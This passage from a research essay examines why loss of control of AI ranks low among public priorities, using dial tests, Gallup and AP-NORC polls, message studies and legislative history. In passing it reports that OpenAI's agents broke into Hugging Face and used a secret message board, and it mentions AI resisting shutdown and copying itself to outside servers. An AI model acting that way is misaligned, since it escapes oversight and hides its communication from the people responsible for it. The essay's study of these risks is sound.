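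In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, Anirudh Dinesh disputed that this was a story about runaway AI. He called it a chain of poor human decisions and objected to talking about AI "like mythology". The two accounts are compatible, because people can lose control of a system through their own bad decisions, but a script that covers only the escape leaves out who failed to prevent it.

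### The Engagious test

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compares two versions of a script about AI risk, one built on company chiefs' warnings and the other on the break-in. Engagious tests messages for companies and advocacy groups. In a dial test, participants move a dial or slider while they listen, which shows researchers which sentences persuade them and which put them off.

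The firm ran the first round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August, each with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It doesn't name the client or give the number of participants or any scores. It describes the winning script as a case for "safety guardrails" and tested an optimistic script as the "opposition", so the client probably wanted to build support for regulating AI.

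Engagious planned to start with problems people already recognised, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then move on to catastrophic risks and the need for regulation. In the first round, the script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported all six proposed policies, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

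For the second round, Engagious dropped the three executives and told the break-in story in simple terms. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and writes that participants stopped treating the future dangers as fearmongering.

The result could mean that people distrusted the executives, that a real event convinced them, or both. The test can't separate these two explanations.

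| Script | Score if the executives were the problem | Score if the event made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' warnings, no break-in (first round) | 40 | 40 |
| Executives' warnings and the break-in | 40 | 60 |
| Neither | 60 | 40 |
| Break-in, no executives (second round) | 60 | 60 |

Engagious tested only the top and bottom rows, where the two explanations predict the same scores. It needed to test one of the middle rows to tell them apart.

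The firm also replaced the complaint that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI didn't recognise in themselves, with the complaint that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. The second script also acknowledged that the danger resembles science fiction and Hollywood films, and participants brought up *2001*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* in response. This is roughly what skluug recommended. It didn't ruin the script, but because other things changed too, nobody can say whether it helped.

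The groups may also have been small. If each round had included 20 conservatives, even a doubling of the number persuaded, from 6 to 12, would have narrowly failed the usual 5 percent significance test.

The event is probably the larger cause. Rethink Priorities found that some people dismiss talk of extinction because they think AI is not a threat yet. A break-in that has already happened is evidence against that view, whereas a different speaker is not. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper by campaigners and policy researchers, attributes the weak response to extinction warnings partly to people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth. Changing the speaker wouldn't remove those obstacles either.

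Still, the first script was unusually dependent on its speakers. The only reason it gave for worrying was that three named men were worried, so people who distrusted the men had no other reason to accept the conclusion. If Amodei explained in an article how an AI might resist correction, readers could judge his explanation as well as Amodei himself.

The new script still relied partly on company sources. According to Fortune, OpenAI first disclosed the agents' secret message board at a security conference on 5 August, between the two rounds. METR and Redwood published their analysis on 26 August, after the last focus group.

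### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to have shown the public the same warning about loss of control while varying whether it was attributed to a company chief, an academic or a former employee. The closest one, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), randomly assigned AI experts to read different texts. Three groups read a passage by Stuart Russell, an academic; Bill Joy, a technologist whose essay is mostly about other technologies; or Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. A fourth group read a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Because the texts differed, if Aschenbrenner's readers had reacted most strongly, the reason could have been his job or the vivid story he tells.

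An earlier study has the same problem. *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, all Americans or Dutch residents. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, then saw one media item, such as a video of Musk or a CNN report on Stephen Hawking, and estimated again. Some items raised estimates more than others, but the items differed in far more than the speaker, so the speaker may not explain the difference.

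In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) did the reverse, showing voters quotations about AI without the speakers' names in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. Sixty percent agreed with a call by Pope Leo XIV for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment, 38 percent with Altman on scientific progress, and 32 percent with the investor Marc Andreessen, who called developing AI a moral obligation. Showing the names to half the sample would have measured how much each name changed agreement. None of these quotations was about losing control of AI.

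The missing experiment would use a warning short enough to sound natural from anyone, such as "We may soon build systems that we can't switch off." Participants would all read the same news story, except that the warning would be attributed to either the chief executive of an AI company, a professor of computer science or a former employee of an AI company. Job titles would work better than names at first, because Musk's name, for example, would also remind readers of his politics.

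Three more groups should read a reassurance from the same three speakers, since the hypothesis about newsrooms mostly concerns company sources who play down the danger. If readers discount an executive's reassurance, heavy use of company sources would do less harm than the hypothesis assumes, except where it leaves less room for other sources in the article. Detecting a difference of d = 0.1 between any two of the six groups would take about 9,420 people in total, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their experiments on headlines.

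## From concern to political priority

Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but hardly any mention AI when pollsters ask them to name the country's biggest problem. The experiments on headlines and speakers mostly measured worry, while the last step in the hypothesis about news sources is political priority, which is much harder to raise than worry.

### Closed and open questions

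AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to a November comparison of polls by the website Our World in Data.

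AP-NORC also asked about something close to loss of control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, and most rated economic growth and the environment as highly important. In these closed questions, the pollster names the subject, and people can call everything important without having to choose between them.

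Every month, Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and may name more than one problem. In July 2026, less than half a percent of the 1,200 adults Gallup interviewed by telephone, about five people at most, gave an answer about computers or technology (Gallup, 2026). The trend table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows the figures for other answers.

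| Problem named | March 2026 | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or poor leadership | 28% | 28% | 25% | 30% |
| Cost of living or inflation | 10% | 11% | 16% | 13% |
| Economy in general | 15% | 11% | 14% | 11% |
| Immigration | 14% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| War in the Middle East | 5% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Healthcare | 3% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Unemployment or jobs | 3% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
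| Advancement of computers or technology | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | 1% |

Gallup's technology category covers more than AI, and it may also miss some answers about AI. For example, Gallup could count "robots will take our jobs" under unemployment. But even if every September answer about unemployment had been about AI, the two categories together would come to only about 2 percent.

Only 1 percent of Gallup's respondents named AI, far fewer than the closed questions would suggest. Respondents named about 1.3 problems each. If the 73 percent who worry about human survival each had ten worries and named 1.3 of them at random, roughly 9 or 10 percent of all respondents would have named AI. AI must therefore rank near the bottom of most worried people's lists, or not come to mind at all.

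The wording of Gallup's question also discourages answers about loss of control in particular, because Gallup asks about the problems "this country" faces "today". Someone who expects AI to escape human control in ten years and threaten everyone on Earth could truthfully name inflation instead.

Open-ended questions understate how much voters care about some issues. Only 3 percent named health care in September, yet in October it was one of midterm voters' three leading priorities, along with the economy and the Iran war (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Health care costs were also among the leading problems in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard 2026). So the 1 percent figure doesn't by itself prove that voters ignore AI.

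But AI has also ranked low in other comparisons with everyday issues. In an AP-NORC survey described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. The pattern extends beyond the United States. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, cited in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

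### Which messages move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* examines which AI risks could close this gap. Its researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

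The survey used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Unlike a rating scale, this forces people to choose between messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, which is plenty for comparing them.

Jobs ranked first and children second. The three messages about children did about equally well, so their success didn't depend on the wording of one message. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six.

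The researchers give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, and when they can't, they tend to play them down and hold on to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth. If an ability doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold in five years, but someone who expects the first six months' gain to repeat ten times would predict elevenfold growth. Finally, people engage most with things they can connect to their own lives, and hardly anyone has met an AI that refused to be switched off. The researchers add that films such as *The Terminator* help people picture loss of control, but also make it seem to belong with superhero villains.

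Their results count against the first reason. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet that theme did moderately well, and participants in focus groups on children kept bringing up two teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The need for a personal connection fits the results better, because parents can easily imagine losing a child. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three mechanisms operates for AI.

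*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a possible counterexample to their argument, because it showed an abstract threat to humanity and still changed opinion. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, people need a concrete example, and a real incident could make loss of control a much better theme. The test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Engagious's script got a better response once it included the break-in.

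A more basic limit is that the method measures only relative strength. If a message about jobs would persuade 60 people in 100 to sign a petition, a message about extinction would rank below it whether it persuaded 50 or 5. Each theme also had only three messages, and one about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real did so badly that it pulled down the whole mental health theme. Nobody in the test signed or wrote anything. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

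In the AP-NORC poll, where people rated goals separately, they rated keeping AI under human control as highly as protecting workers. When people had to choose between messages, they preferred those about jobs to those about existential risk. Part of that difference must come from the wording, since keeping AI under human control sounds far more reasonable than preventing extinction.

### A different kind of advice

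*Framing the Social Implications of AI*, released in May 2026 by the FrameWorks Institute, an American communications non-profit, also advises campaigners to move away from existential threats, but for other reasons. The institute's researchers want the public to understand that AI reproduces the biases in its data and serves powerful interests. They recommend defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are".

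That added phrase works much like a "not the Terminator" disclaimer. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over". They seemed reassured when they read that AI has no consciousness, and began to talk about it as a technology that people control. FrameWorks counts this as a success because people who are less focused on existential fears can turn their attention to bias and regulation.

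This is the nearest thing to evidence that a passing reassurance can reduce fear of losing control of AI, and it comes from FrameWorks, a non-profit critical of the technology companies. FrameWorks treats the fear of a takeover as a misconception throughout, so it doesn't consider whether the change left people worse informed. That is possible, because a system can resist shutdown without being conscious.

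The evidence for this effect is thin, however. According to FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the large experiments, which ran from July 2022 to March 2023 with 7,867 American adults, mainly measured whether people understood bias in AI. The signs that existential fears faded come from smaller studies: interviews, focus groups with 36 people, and a pilot, with no control group, in which 250 people answered the same questions before and after reading a definition.

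The two sets of advice conflict over jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* treats the fear of unemployment as the best way to mobilise people. FrameWorks treats it as an obstacle because it stems from the idea that AI is opposed to humans, which can obscure the fact that people build and direct these systems. A campaigner against biased policing software and one for a pause in AI development could therefore both follow the research and end up with opposite messages. Neither study measured whether its messages made anyone rank AI higher among the country's problems.

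*From Catastrophic to Concrete* favors laws against catastrophic risks, and it also suggests that public anger over jobs and children could bring them about. A suicide linked to a chatbot might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against loss of control. If this theory is right, coverage of near-term harms could raise the political priority of loss of control, contrary to the hypothesis about news sources.

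They admit that this could fail. For example, a legislature might respond to a suicide linked to a chatbot by passing an age limit. Lawmakers may then feel they have dealt with AI, even though an age limit does nothing to stop an AI agent from copying itself to outside servers.

### Whether coverage moves priorities

No published study appears to compare the volume of AI news with the public's priorities month by month, as agenda-setting researchers have done for other issues. A few comparisons give a rough idea of how the two are related.

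After ChatGPT's release, AI coverage grew about sixfold on the news sites that Ryazanov and his co-authors studied. Gallup's technology category was still at 1 percent or less in every month from March to September 2026, so it can't have risen by much more than a point since then. If coverage had moved priorities as strongly as it seemed to in Chapel Hill in 1968, the rise would probably have been larger. But AI stories may still have been a small share of all news, and agenda-setting theory is about how issues rank against one another.

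*From Catastrophic to Concrete* compares news events with Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, but remained very low compared with other searches about AI. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November barely affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after press reports of three deaths, in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the August 2025 reports.

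This suggests that stories about identifiable victims lead people to look for a political response, while warnings from experts don't. It isn't proof, because the people searching for regulation might be students or lobbyists. The deaths and the coverage also happened at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the interest came from the press. According to the same paper, about 60 percent of people polled were concerned about loss of control throughout this period, so the surge in coverage in 2023 apparently had little effect on that concern either.

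A better study would compare similar AI incidents that got different amounts of coverage because of what else was in the news. For example, one might happen in a quiet week and another a month later, in the week a war starts. If answers to open-ended polls changed after the first but not the second, coverage would be the likely cause. The study would need a larger sample than Gallup's, because a category at 1 percent of 1,200 people can move by half a point either way by chance. The small rise in August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face break-in, therefore means very little.

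In December 2023, Erich Grunewald argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that attention to existential risk from AI had probably not displaced work on its current harms. He looked at policies adopted since the warnings about existential risk gained attention, search interest, the Twitter followings of people who campaign on current harms, fundraising by organisations that work on them, and parallels with environmentalism. He thought none of these was conclusive alone, but that together they gave some reason to doubt that concern about existential risk distracts from current harms.

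The main weakness in Grunewald's argument is that interest in every AI topic was growing in 2023. If donations to a group that fights biased software rose by 50 percent, they might have risen by 80 percent had nobody mentioned extinction. He was also writing on a forum where many readers consider extinction the more important problem. Still, people who claim that extinction talk has drained money from work on current harms should be able to name a group that lost funding, and Grunewald at least looked for one.

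### How the argument reached two legislatures

In February 2024, the Communications and Digital Committee of Britain's House of Lords published a report on large language models. The committee concluded that apocalyptic warnings about threats to human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. It considered existential risks almost certain not to appear within three years and very unlikely to appear within ten.

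The committee's view is close to that of the *Nature* editorial of the previous June and to what Aidan Gomez and Nick Clegg were saying on behalf of AI companies. These similarities don't show where the committee got its view. It took evidence from academics, officials and campaigners as well as companies, and its report warned that large technology firms might capture the regulators. A committee that had simply adopted the industry's view would be unlikely to have included that warning. Its members also don't stand for election, so voters' priorities influence them less than they influence members of the House of Commons.

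In the United States, by contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in the magazine *Reason* that criticized the bill, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI should be a priority for the next Congress.

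The bill appeared about two months after the Hugging Face break-in and in the same month as Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. AP-NORC found that month that most adults thought AI was moving too fast. Any of these might have encouraged the sponsors, but the timing doesn't show that they did, since the sponsors might already have been planning the bill. One bill with two sponsors also doesn't show that Congress as a whole ranks loss of control any higher than before.

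The bill shows that a politician may act on an issue that almost nobody names in Gallup's polling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites research showing that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions largely decide the policy. If so, a few determined legislators can introduce a bill without public pressure, but they will struggle to pass it against organised opposition.

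Job loss seems to have become a political priority in a more conventional way. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (June 2026) reports that AI's effects on workers were barely on the policy agenda before 2026, especially at the federal level. Then public anxiety, a backlash against technology companies and competition for votes in an election year produced a rush of proposals. This fits the message test, in which the jobs theme mobilised people most.

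Public opinion alone is a poor guide to what governments do about AI. In December 2025, for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first. Of the approaches the study compared, the American one, which favours innovation and the market, matched these preferences least, even among Americans.

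### Other explanations for the low priority

Newsroom habits are only one possible reason why loss of control ranks low, and at least four others have some evidence behind them.

Incidents could affect political priorities more than interviews do. Suicides linked to chatbots led people to search for regulation, while the extinction statement apparently did not, despite its famous signatories. If incidents matter more, loss of control should become a higher priority as more AI agents misbehave, whoever reporters quote. Under the company-source hypothesis, the rise would be smaller when reports rely on company spokespeople. This can be tested because many newsrooms will cover the same incident with different sources.

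People's own experience of AI makes them more likely to take near-term harms seriously. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 percent of American workers worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. A translator whose clients have started sending her machine drafts to correct can see the threat to her job without reading about it in the news. Someone who uses an obedient chatbot every day, however, may find it hard to imagine an AI that won't stop when told to. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety, though expecting to be affected by AI isn't the same as having used it.

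The third explanation is that political parties have given voters few cues. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want AI kept under human control. When the parties agree on an issue, candidates have little to argue about and, under Bennett's indexing hypothesis, reporters have fewer officials to quote.

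Findings differ on how much politics shapes opinion on AI rules. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, seeing AI as risky made a difference to people's support for regulation, but their left-right position did not. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's rules were adequate. The German study grouped people by the party they meant to vote for, which may capture cues from party leaders that a left-right scale misses. Its interviews also took place while the European Union's AI Act was in political dispute.

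American opinion could go the same way. Democrats are already 22 points more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. If the parties take opposite sides, loss of control may become a bigger campaign issue but concern fewer Republicans.

The last explanation is that AI risks such as loss of control compete with other issues, however newspapers cover them. This competition probably accounts for most of AI's low ranking. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation has been Americans' most important issue for four years and that its importance reached a new high in early October. Americans were also concerned about a war with Iran.

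One AI issue, data centres, did become prominent in major midterm races in 2026, according to Ortutay and Sanders, and EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Yet environmental harm barely figured in the 27-country count of news up to October 2024. Coverage of data centres has surely grown since, but a planned building near someone's house can make an issue political before the national press covers it much.

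Gallup's question can't show whether newsroom habits have pushed loss of control down relative to near-term harms, because both are close to zero. In September, 1 percent of respondents named unemployment of any kind, the same share as named technology. A more useful poll would use the forced choices of the message test and mix AI risks with other political issues. Respondents would see four problems at a time, such as inflation, AI taking jobs, AI that people can no longer switch off, and immigration, and pick the one the government should deal with first. Repeated every month, the poll would show how far each AI risk is from the issues that decide elections, and whether the gap between the two AI risks changes when the coverage does.
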